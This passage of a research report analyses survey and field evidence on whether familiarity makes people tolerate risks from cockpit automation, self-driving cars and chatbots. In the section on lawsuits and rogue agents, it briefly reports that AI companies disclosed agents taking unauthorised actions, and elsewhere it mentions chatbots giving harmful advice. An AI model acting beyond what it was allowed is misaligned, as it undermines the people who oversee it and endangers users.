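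Two months after the Asiana crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, received a broad review of cockpit automation. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) had studied safety and operational data, including notes by observers who sat in cockpits on normal flights. These notes avoid the main weakness of crash reports, though crews may behave better when observed. The review, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, raised concerns about the complexity of the systems and declining knowledge and skills among pilots. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene.

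Aviation has dealt with these problems mainly through training. In 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand and required more training in monitoring. ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, later took up the working group's concerns in *Recommendation 16-10*, on how airlines should manage a plane's flight path.

Information about lapses on the road is much poorer. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing, that manufacturers can be slow to learn of crashes, and that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report. Drivers who look up just in time to avoid a crash also have no confidential system for reporting the lapse, as pilots do.

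Airlines have lower death rates partly because air traffic controllers keep planes apart and a crew at cruising altitude often has minutes to correct a mistake, so the rates are not a fair measure of how well airlines control complacency. Trained pilots can be complacent too, and 16 of them missed a quarter of their altitude calls in a simulator. Aviation is better at stopping a lapse from becoming a crash, though not always. Before the Asiana crash, an FAA test pilot had objected to similar autothrottle behavior in the Boeing 787, but the objection led to little more than an explanation in the 787's manual.

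Private flying is a somewhat fairer comparison with private driving. Private pilots usually fly alone, train less often than airline pilots and have no airline to analyse their flights. Their fatal accident rate is many times higher than that of airlines. This suggests that the airlines' institutions matter, although small planes also have fewer backup systems and often use airfields with less equipment.

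Car owners cannot hire a second driver, and training may not help them much. The Volvo and Tesla volunteers each had about 90 minutes of personal instruction, probably more than most buyers get, and many still became less attentive. Aviation's reporting would be easier to copy, because many new cars already have cameras facing the driver and a data connection to the manufacturer. Carmakers could use these to measure how attention changes over months in far more people than any field trial has followed.

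## Repeated surveys on self-driving cars

Most Americans have never supervised or ridden in an automated car, so surveys are the main evidence about what they will tolerate. Surveys that repeat the same question for years can show whether people get used to a technology and how they react to accidents. The longest such series on self-driving cars began in 2016 and shows no lasting decline in fear.

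### AAA's yearly question

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motor clubs, asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, would trust it, or are unsure. The last column of the table leaves out people who were unsure. The 2020 figure for fear and the 2025 figure for "unsure" are each 100% minus the other two answers.

| Survey | Method | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it | Afraid, among those not unsure |
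|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Phone | 75% | – | – | – |
| January 2017 | Phone | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| Late 2017 | Phone | 63% | – | – | – |
| April 2018 | Phone | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
| January 2019 | Phone | 71% | – | – | – |
| January 2020 | Mostly online | 60% | 28% | 12% | 83% |
| 2021 | Mostly online | 54% | 32% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 | Mostly online | 55% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| January 2023 | Mostly online | 68% | 23% | 9% | 88% |
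| Early 2024 | Mostly online | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| January 2025 | Mostly online | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

Sources differ on both 2017 figures. For January, AAA (2017) wrote that "three-quarters" of drivers were afraid, while Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, gives 78%. The 78% figure is more precise and close to the 77% left after subtracting the shares of drivers who gave the other two answers in AAA's survey that month. Rounding could account for the one-point difference. For the end of the year, Digital Trends' *Nearly 3 in 4 Americans are reportedly afraid of self-driving cars* gives 73%, but AAA's own releases give 63%.

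Most or all of the fall in drivers' reported fear of self-driving cars, from 73% in April 2018 to 55% in 2022, is probably an artefact of a change in survey method. In 2020 AAA switched from phone interviews to a mostly online panel, and its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The share of unsure drivers was four times as high in the first online survey as in April 2018, perhaps because people find it easier to tick "unsure" on a screen than to volunteer it to an interviewer. Among drivers who gave a definite answer, 78% were afraid in 2018 and 79% in 2022. The share who would trust the car fell over the same period.

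### The rise after the Uber crash

AAA surveyed drivers in April 2018, a month after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The share who feared self-driving cars was ten percentage points higher than in late 2017. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributed the increase to high-profile crashes.

Sampling error alone is very unlikely to have produced a change of that size. If two separate surveys have margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin on the difference between them is

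√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

AAA gave no margin of error for April 2018, but for samples of about 1,000 people it gave 3 points in 2017 and 4 points in 2019. If the margin was 4 points for both surveys, the margin on the difference is 5.7 points, so the share of people who were afraid probably rose by between 4 and 16 points.

It is less certain that the crash caused all of the rise. The late 2017 figure was lower than those from the other four phone surveys, which all fell between 71% and 78%. Fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017 for no obvious reason, and Fortune (2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year before. If something temporary, such as a run of optimistic news, had pushed the figure down, part of the rise in April was a return to normal. Looking back over the series, AAA (2019) described feelings as "mostly unchanged". The April survey also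 followed the fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, so it cannot isolate the effect of the Uber crash.

AAA was surprised that fear rose most among Millennials, from 49% to 64%. But if Millennials made up about a quarter of each sample, the margin of error on that change would be around 11 points, so their reaction may have been no stronger than anyone else's.

The higher level of fear lasted at least ten months after the crash. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) put it at 71% in January 2019, about the same as in April and still eight points above late 2017. The series can't be followed further because its method changed, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate survey, usually in July and August. Its *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022) found that attitudes changed only marginally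 between 2018 and 2020. Attitudes should have recovered over those two years if the crash had caused a brief scare, so either the effect persisted or it was smaller than ten points to begin with.

Fear in AAA's surveys barely changed after the first well-known death in a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. It was 75% early that year and 78% in January 2017, a difference well within sampling error. People may have found the Tesla crash less alarming than the Uber crash because it killed a driver who had chosen to use the system, rather than a pedestrian. But the next survey came eight months after the Tesla crash, and a short reaction could have faded by then.

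### A larger rise without a comparable accident

Fear rose even more in 2022, a year with no accident as prominent as the Uber crash. Engram's *Would You Get in a Self-Driving Car?* reports that fear was at 54% in 2021, and it was at 55% in 2022. Puma's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* reports 68% by January 2023. Trust fell from 15% to 9% over the same year, according to The Autopian. The 13-point rise in fear is about twice the margin of error for the difference, and it does not come from a change in method.

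Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said the organisation had not expected the rise. He suggested that crashes by drivers who relied too heavily on existing systems might explain it. Those systems only partly automated driving, so if he is right, crashes in cars that needed a driver made people more afraid of driverless cars. People could easily confuse the two, since 22% of Americans in the same survey expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision. The explanation is also plausible because people in Longoni and colleagues' experiments generalised from one failed algorithm to others, but AAA did not test it.

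In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reports that 66% of drivers were afraid in AAA's next survey, two points lower than before the crash. This suggests that the crash caused no lasting national rise in fear. Perhaps the most easily alarmed drivers were already afraid, or the story mattered mainly to people who lived near the cars.

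Fear has eased a little since then. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61% of drivers were afraid in January 2025, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that trust had recovered to 13%. The five-point fall in fear over one year could be due to chance, but the seven-point fall over two years slightly exceeds the margin of error. Still, more drivers were afraid in 2025 than in 2021, when far fewer robotaxis were on the road. AAA does not appear to have published a figure for 2026.

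The series shows one rise after a crash, a larger rise without a crash of that kind, and no rise after one notorious crash. Accidents may well affect opinion, but they explain only part of the changes. A yearly survey cannot detect a reaction that comes and goes within a few months.

### More comfort with partial automation, less with robotaxis

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked about 2,000 drivers a year how comfortable they would be using several kinds of fully automated transport. Between 2019 and 2025, comfort with robotaxis, buses, rental cars and people's own cars fell, while comfort with trains and subways rose significantly. The fall for robotaxis was therefore not part of a general turn against automation. Such a turn, or a growing reluctance to give positive answers, should have lowered comfort with trains too.

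Over the same period, drivers also became more likely to trust partial driving automation to prevent crashes and to choose it for their next car, and every concern about it that the survey covered declined. But trust in fully self-driving cars fell. By 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car might malfunction, compared with 47% for partial automation.

Most newer cars in the United States now have partial automation, and people worry less about the version that has become common, as would be expected from risk normalization. This looks more like habituation than learning, because the insurance evidence for the systems' safety is weak and drivers' attention lapsed in the Volvo and Tesla trials. However, the Foundation cites research that found safety benefits, and the systems may have become smoother and easier to use since 2019.

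The Foundation thinks news of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes may have shaped opinion of fully self-driving cars. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey included no question about what coverage people had seen.

Gallup found a similar split between expectation and confidence. Compared with 2018, more Americans expect driverless cars to be common within five years, but fewer are confident in their safety, and the share who would want to own one has not changed.

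Surveys with different questions should not be joined into a single trend. In February 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that they would feel little or no comfort on a driverless ride, including 43% who would feel none, as Bishop reports. In Pew's late 2021 survey, more than 60% said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, according to HealthDay (2026). These figures do not establish that unease grew, because someone can be uncomfortable with a ride and still take it. In July 2025, Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found that 56% were unlikely to try a robotaxi if one were available. In an AAA survey that January, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in one. Together, these polls establish at most that a majority of Americans remain reluctant.

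### Waymo's crash record

People who were learning from evidence should have become more comfortable with robotaxis, because the evidence for Waymo has improved greatly since 2019. The company reports its safety as a percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers. To compare that with the safety people demand in experiments, one can convert it into a ratio:

times as safe = 1 / (1 − reduction)

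A 68% reduction makes a car about 3.1 times as safe, and an 80% reduction makes it 5 times as safe. This ratio grows quickly as the reduction nears 100%, so small differences between high percentages mean large differences in the ratio.

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with federal regulators, and used police records to estimate how often human drivers crash on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, which makes them about 6.7 times as safe on that measure. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, or 25 times as safe,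 but the confidence interval ran from 87% to 99%, so the true ratio could be anything from about 8 to 100.

Waymo later estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries over 270 million miles, or about 3.1 per million miles. How many times as safe they were as human drivers depends on the estimated human crash rate. If human drivers would have had 4 such crashes per million miles on the same streets, Waymo's cars had 0.9 and were about 4.5 times as safe. If human drivers would have had 5, Waymo's cars had 1.9 and were about 2.7 times as safe. The comparison therefore depends as much on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers chose, as on the count of Waymo's own crashes.

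Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. The average also includes highways and rural roads, where Waymo does little of its driving.

Waymo seems to have passed the four-to-five-times standard that Liu and colleagues inferred, at least on serious injuries. Yet its safety record has had little effect on the average American's opinion. Only 7% of Americans in YouGov's May 2026 poll thought that a driverless car was safer than one driven by an average person. Some people will not have seen the figures, and others may reasonably distrust a company's account of its own safety. People may also be judging all driverless cars, including those from companies with much worse or much shorter records.

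The record may have had more influence on people's choices. YouGov measured a growing willingness to consider Waymo in 2026. The record could have contributed to that, but so could the company's arrival in more cities.

### How many people have ridden

Researchers need to know who has ridden in a self-driving car to test whether riding makes people more tolerant, but surveys disagree on how many people have. Pew found that 5% of adults had, Batur and Pendyala found 7%, and Gallup found about 10%, according to Gizmodo.

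All of these shares look too high. Five percent of American adults is about 13 million people, and 10% is about 27 million. Waymo, by far the largest operator, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and fewer than 5 million the year before. Some of its rides carry several people, but many go to regular customers. Even if almost nobody had ridden twice, 10% of adults could hardly have taken a ride.

A local survey supports the same conclusion. Between February and May 2026, the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service. The national share is probably much lower, because most of the country has no robotaxis.

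Some respondents probably counted a trip in a friend's Tesla, with the friend supervising, or on a slow shuttle at an exhibition as a ride in a self-driving car. In a large online survey, a few people also tick the wrong box, and when the true share of riders is only a few percent, they can make up much of the group recorded as riders. Mixing these people with robotaxi customers probably makes the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders look smaller than it is, unless the people who answered wrongly are unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

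### Riders and non-riders

Even so, the gap is wide. In Pew's survey, 40% of past riders were "extremely" or "very" comfortable, the top two levels, compared with 5% of other adults. Batur and Pendyala found a gap of 72% to 21% on an easier question. Most riders in Pew's survey were still less than very comfortable, so a ride does not seem to remove people's doubts completely.

People choose whether to ride, and that could in principle explain the whole gap. If riding changed nobody's mind, Pew's figures would mean that about 30% of very comfortable adults had taken a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. That ninefold difference is large but not absurd. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, against 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The difference by age was more than tenfold, with 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 having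 ridden and 1.1% of those 65 and over. People who were younger, more educated or had higher incomes also tended to be more comfortable with driverless cars. People who like the idea of driverless cars are surely even more likely to seek out a ride than people who just belong to a group that tends to like it.

The same problem affects surveys of car owners. AAA found in 2019 that drivers whose cars had a feature such as lane keeping or automatic braking were about 68% more likely to trust it than drivers without it. Many of the drivers with the feature had paid extra for it because they trusted it, though AAA took the difference as evidence that experience builds trust.

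Comparisons between cities avoid part of this difficulty, because residents do not individually decide whether Waymo comes to town. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) reports that people in cities where Waymo operates are more accepting of self-driving vehicles than people elsewhere, most of whom remain skeptical. Seeing the cars every day without incident may reassure people who never ride in them. But Waymo chooses its cities, and it has reason to start where residents and politicians are friendly. Any reassurance also seems limited, since most residents in the Los Angeles survey remained skeptical of the cars' safety. Surveying a city before and after the cars arrive, and a similar city without them at the same times, would provide much better evidence.

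Familiarity may also change how people behave around self-driving cars. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, only 22% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one, but about a quarter of adults would be more willing to cross the street in front of one than in front of a human driver, because they trust it to stop. Pedestrians who act on that trust would be relying on the car's software for their safety, much as complacent drivers do.

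People who become more comfortable with self-driving cars may still want public control over them. In the same survey, 74% of adults, riders included, wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport.

### The same people before and after

Researchers who survey the same people twice can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who answers. In surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 316 drivers answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Each time, they chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier.

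According to the Foundation's percentages, 107 of the 316 people at first preferred a car that could drive itself completely, at least under some conditions. Five years later, 80 did. Fifty-four people had switched to preferring a lower level of automation, and 27 had switched the other way. Some of this movement is noise, because people answer inconsistently and anyone who starts at the top level can only move down. But if noise were the only cause, roughly equal numbers should have switched in each direction, whereas twice as many switched down as up.

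After five years of hearing about self-driving cars, these drivers were, on balance, less keen on them. They were not a representative sample, and very few are likely to have ridden in a robotaxi during that time. Their answers are evidence against the idea that people get used to a technology simply because time passes, but they do not show how riding in a self-driving car affects attitudes.

Evidence on actual rides is thinner. After a public trial of a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas, many passengers who answered an AAA questionnaire reported feeling better about the technology. They had volunteered for both the ride and the questionnaire, and they had to remember how they had felt beforehand. In China, Peng Liu and Zhigang Xu found in a 2020 paper that direct experience of self-driving vehicles made ambivalent people more positive. This suggests that a ride does change some minds, but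 a single good trip could sway ambivalent people most easily, so the effect on people who firmly oppose the cars may be much smaller.

A lottery would give a clearer answer. Researchers could offer free robotaxi rides to a random half of a city's residents and question everyone several months later. Not everyone would accept, and some people without the offer would ride anyway, so the effect of riding would be

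effect of a ride = difference in comfort ÷ difference in the share who rode

where both differences are between people who received the offer and people who did not. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second took a ride, and 34% and 28% were then comfortable, the effect would be 6 ÷ 25, or 24 percentage points. It would apply only to people who rode because of the offer, and only if the offer had no influence on comfort except by leading them to ride.

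Even a large effect would not show whether people had learned or habituated. Researchers would need to ask separately about the smoothness of the ride and the chance of a serious crash, because passengers can judge smoothness from one trip, but one safe trip gives them almost no evidence about crash risk. If passengers became more optimistic about both by the same amount, most of the change in their crash estimates would be habituation. Researchers could also show Waymo's crash record to half of each group to measure how much real evidence changes people's minds.

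## Repeated surveys and usage records on chatbots

Chatbots are a bigger test than robotaxis of whether familiarity makes people tolerate risk, because far more people use them. In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, and about a quarter used one every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed high as chatbots have spread, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't make people tolerate a technology's risks.

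### Concern and use since 2021

Pew regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the answers, from Pew Research Center (2026), with the share of adults who reported using ChatGPT in the nearest earlier survey.

| Survey on concern | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Used ChatGPT |
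|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people had used it by that summer, so much of the change probably came from hearing about the technology. Use then more than doubled over three years, while concern hardly changed. The growth in use may be slightly understated because Pew changed its question. Until 2025 it asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, but in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" it, which leaves out people who tried it and stopped.

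These figures count against the simple claim that exposure makes a population less worried. They are weaker evidence about individual users, because

change in national concern = effect of use × change in the share who use it

if nothing else changes. Suppose that using ChatGPT made a person 10 percentage points less likely to be concerned. Its spread from 18% to 44% of adults would then have lowered national concern by only 2.6 points, about the margin of error on the difference between two such surveys. A little extra worry among everyone else could have hidden it. An effect of 40 points would have lowered concern by about 10 points, which would be much harder to miss.

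Young adults use chatbots the most, and they have become more worried. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up 24 points from 2021. Among all adults, the share rose 15 points. Young people also have most of their working lives ahead of them, so they may have more to fear from AI in the job market.

Two other series show the same trend. Research!America, which commissions surveys on health and science, asks people to choose whether AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives or presents significant risks to their quality of life through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. Its article *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49%, while the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%. The article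 dates the first survey as both 2020 and August 2023, so it is unclear whether the rise began before ChatGPT.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, put the same 86 questions to 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and to 1,169 others between April and June 2023. Its report, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023), found that perceived threat from AI rose significantly. The timing agrees with Pew's series, but the comparison ends in 2023, before the years of heaviest use.

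Gallup's is the only series in which people seemed to be getting used to AI, and the change did not last. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

### Why concern has not fallen

Lima and colleagues' comparison of 25 countries suggests that a fast-growing technology may alarm people even while they use it. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a poll that autumn by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In 2023, 49% of the Sentience Institute's respondents called the pace too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The three questions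 differ, so the results don't make a reliable trend.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. Concern jumped when chatbots first appeared, but from 2024 to 2026 the share of adults using ChatGPT grew by a steady ten or eleven points a year while the product became much more common. Under the rough formula based on Lima and colleagues' results, concern should have fallen. It did not, perhaps because AI kept gaining new abilities, which user counts do not measure.

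Some people may use chatbots because their jobs demand it, but more than half of users did not use them for work at all. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. As 59% of adults had a job, that comes to about 22% of all adults, compared with the 49% who used chatbots for any purpose.

Usefulness explains chatbot use better than enjoyment does. Among users, 86% searched for information with chatbots and 61% thought chatbots made them more productive, but only 36% enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount. People can also use AI more without trusting it more. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac,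 sees "deep hesitation, not deep trust" in these results (quoted in The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*).

People might also accept their own use of AI while fearing what it will do to society. In Pew's survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. Respondents were less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, though more still expected it to be negative (31%) than positive (23%). In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

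Someone who thinks AI is dangerous for society has little reason to stop using it, because other people will go on using it. An office worker who gives up ChatGPT, for example, loses a useful tool but is no safer from an employer who automates the job. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of tolerance for risks that people face whether or not they use a chatbot.

Jobs are also a large part of what worries people about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's, the share giving a similar answer rose from 56% to 70% in under a year. People can become more concerned about AI because of jobs without becoming less tolerant of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

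Questions about policy come closer to measuring tolerance. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in 2023 survey data that people who perceived more risk were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans in September 2026 supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The two 2026 results each come from one point in time, so they cannot show whether tolerance has changed.

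### Dutch opinion in ChatGPT's first year

The American surveys mostly use different respondents each time or report only national totals. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) instead followed a panel of Dutch adults through 2023. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT would set off a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat, and whether the news media would drive it.

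The panel began with 2,216 people, recruited to match the population on gender, age, education and region. The last four of its five waves included questions about ChatGPT. The table shows how many people remained after Dubèl and colleagues removed careless respondents. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT rated its effects.

| | January–February | March–April | July–August | September–October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
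| People in the analysis | 1,212 | 1,083 | 910 | 750 |
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society, from 1 (none) to 7 (large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Society worse (1) or better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Perceptions of ChatGPT did not become more negative over the ten months. The average rating began and ended slightly on the "worse" side of the midpoint of 4. Dubèl and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that views became a little more positive. But the model adjusts for each person's previous rating, so it cannot use anyone's first one. It therefore starts from the low point in spring, and the improvement is largely a recovery from that dip.

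The 0.26-point dip is larger than chance would usually produce. People who had only just heard of ChatGPT made up about 22% of those who gave ratings that spring. They could have caused the whole dip only if their ratings averaged about 2.4, which seems too low, so some people who already knew of ChatGPT probably turned against it for a few months.

For the news analysis, the researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news titles. Software translated each sentence about ChatGPT into English and classified it as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers then estimated what coverage each person had seen from the titles they usually read. People with more exposure were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. The model predicts that, among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, 54% of those with fairly high exposure would hear of it by the next survey wave,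 compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure.

The tone of the coverage had no measurable effect on opinions. However, the proportion of negative sentences fell over the year and the proportion of neutral ones rose. The study therefore could not test how opinions respond when coverage turns alarming, which is when Kasperson and colleagues would expect the most amplification.

Concern in Pew's American series rose by 14 points over roughly the same period. The two results may be compatible, because Pew asked about AI in general and ran its earlier survey in December 2022, a month or more before the first Dutch ratings. If Dutch opinion became more negative within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the panel started too late to measure the change. The panel also provides little evidence on whether people get used to AI's risks by using it. It recorded who had tried ChatGPT, but the analysis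 grouped them with people who had only heard of it.

### After the lawsuits and the rogue agents

In 2025, families sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers, and in 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions. The table shows the closest measurements before and after these events.

| | Before the 2025 lawsuits | After them | After the first warnings about agents |
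|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | – |
| Use ChatGPT (Pew) | 34%, early 2025 | 44%, February 2026 | – |

Between 2025 and 2026, expectations of harm rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's series and by 8 in Gallup's, while Pew's measure barely changed. The lawsuits may have contributed to the rises, but these surveys cannot isolate their effect. Fear of job losses grew even more in Quinnipiac's polls. The share of people with no opinion on harm fell from 18% to 11%, so part of the increase may have come from people making up their minds.

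More adults used ChatGPT after the lawsuits than before, which rules out a large, lasting drop in adult use but not a brief one. The polls in the table are months apart, too far to detect a short reaction. For that, researchers would need polls from the weeks before and after a lawsuit, or company records of daily users and cancelled subscriptions. Surveys of adults also leave out teenagers, the group most directly concerned.

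The agent disclosures had no visible effect on answers to the one question asked both before and after them. Quinnipiac describes the September result as little changed from March. The same poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result to compare this with, so it cannot be attributed to the disclosures. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. Many people may have already expected AI agents to misbehave, in which case they learned little from the news. The poll also came out on September 30, so it does not reflect what companies disclosed in October.

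### Warnings about extinction

Critics have argued that warnings about possible human extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none.

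Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. People seem able to worry about both kinds of risk at once, at least during the few minutes the experiments covered.

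Campaigns may also be more effective when they focus on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and report that concern rises when the messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that messages about extinction have not kept people engaged. Some of them work for organisations that run public campaigns, so they have a professional interest in which messages work.

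A warning may have more effect on people who are new to the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard to about 180 people. A physicist, Greg Kestin, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

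| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

People who knew the subject may have changed less because they had already heard the arguments and had less to learn from them, rather than because they had grown numb to warnings. They were not more alarmed to begin with, since all the groups started with similar estimates, but they may have been surer of their views.

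The figures are too weak to support much more than that. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the speaker helped write the paper. People may also have felt pressure to give higher estimates after listening to him. Nobody surveyed them again, so the changes could have faded within days.

None of these studies compares a warning with an incident among similar people. News of an incident can change opinions in the short term, as it did in Longoni and colleagues' experiments. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning people to read about an actual incident, a warning or neither.

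### Why people learn less from chatbot harms than from crashes

Chatbot harms are seldom recorded the way robotaxi crashes are. A crash happens at a known time and place, often in front of witnesses, and adds to the company's crash record. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. Those conversations are usually private, and someone who follows bad advice may never find out it was bad.

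Even a harm that comes to light can be hard to attribute to a chatbot. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users would have a mental health crisis in a given year anyway, and that a chatbot raises the risk by 5%. A million users would have about 1,050 crises instead of 1,000. Chance alone can easily move that count by 60 in either direction, so the 50 extra cases would probably go unnoticed even if someone knew the normal rate and counted every crisis. An investigator looking at one case at a time would also struggle to tell whether the chatbot caused it, because most of these people would have had a crisis without the chatbot. Fifty extra robotaxi crashes would be easier to notice, because each would leave a damaged car and a report.

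Many harms are also small for each person and spread across many people. If a chatbot makes millions of people slightly worse at judging medical claims, no single day or victim stands out for journalists to report. The cases that become public tend to be extreme ones in which a family has obtained the messages and gone to court, so they are weak evidence of how common the harm is.

Users get regular feedback on small errors, such as a wrong date or an invented reference, which may be why their trust in AI's information has stayed low as use has grown. They get almost no feedback on serious harms, so a dangerous chatbot can seem safe to nearly everyone who uses it, and a company that makes its chatbot safer has no measure as simple as a crash rate to prove it. Public concern about these harms therefore depends mostly on news stories, warnings and general feelings about AI, and it can rise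 or fall without any change in the danger.

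## What travellers, companies and governments did after accidents

How strongly people respond to an accident often has little to do with how many people it killed. The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after a crash killed 189 people in 2018, but California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off its roads in 2023 after a crash that killed nobody. Whether either response was reasonable depends on what people knew at the time, which was usually much less than investigators later found.

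### Driving instead of flying after September 11

On September 11, 2001, terrorists crashed four hijacked American airliners, killing nearly 3,000 people, including about 250 on the planes. Although this was an attack rather than an accident, it led to the best-known estimate of how many people can die from avoiding a danger. Many Americans stopped flying for a while. Driving is more dangerous per mile than flying, so the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer predicted that road deaths would rise if some of these people drove instead.

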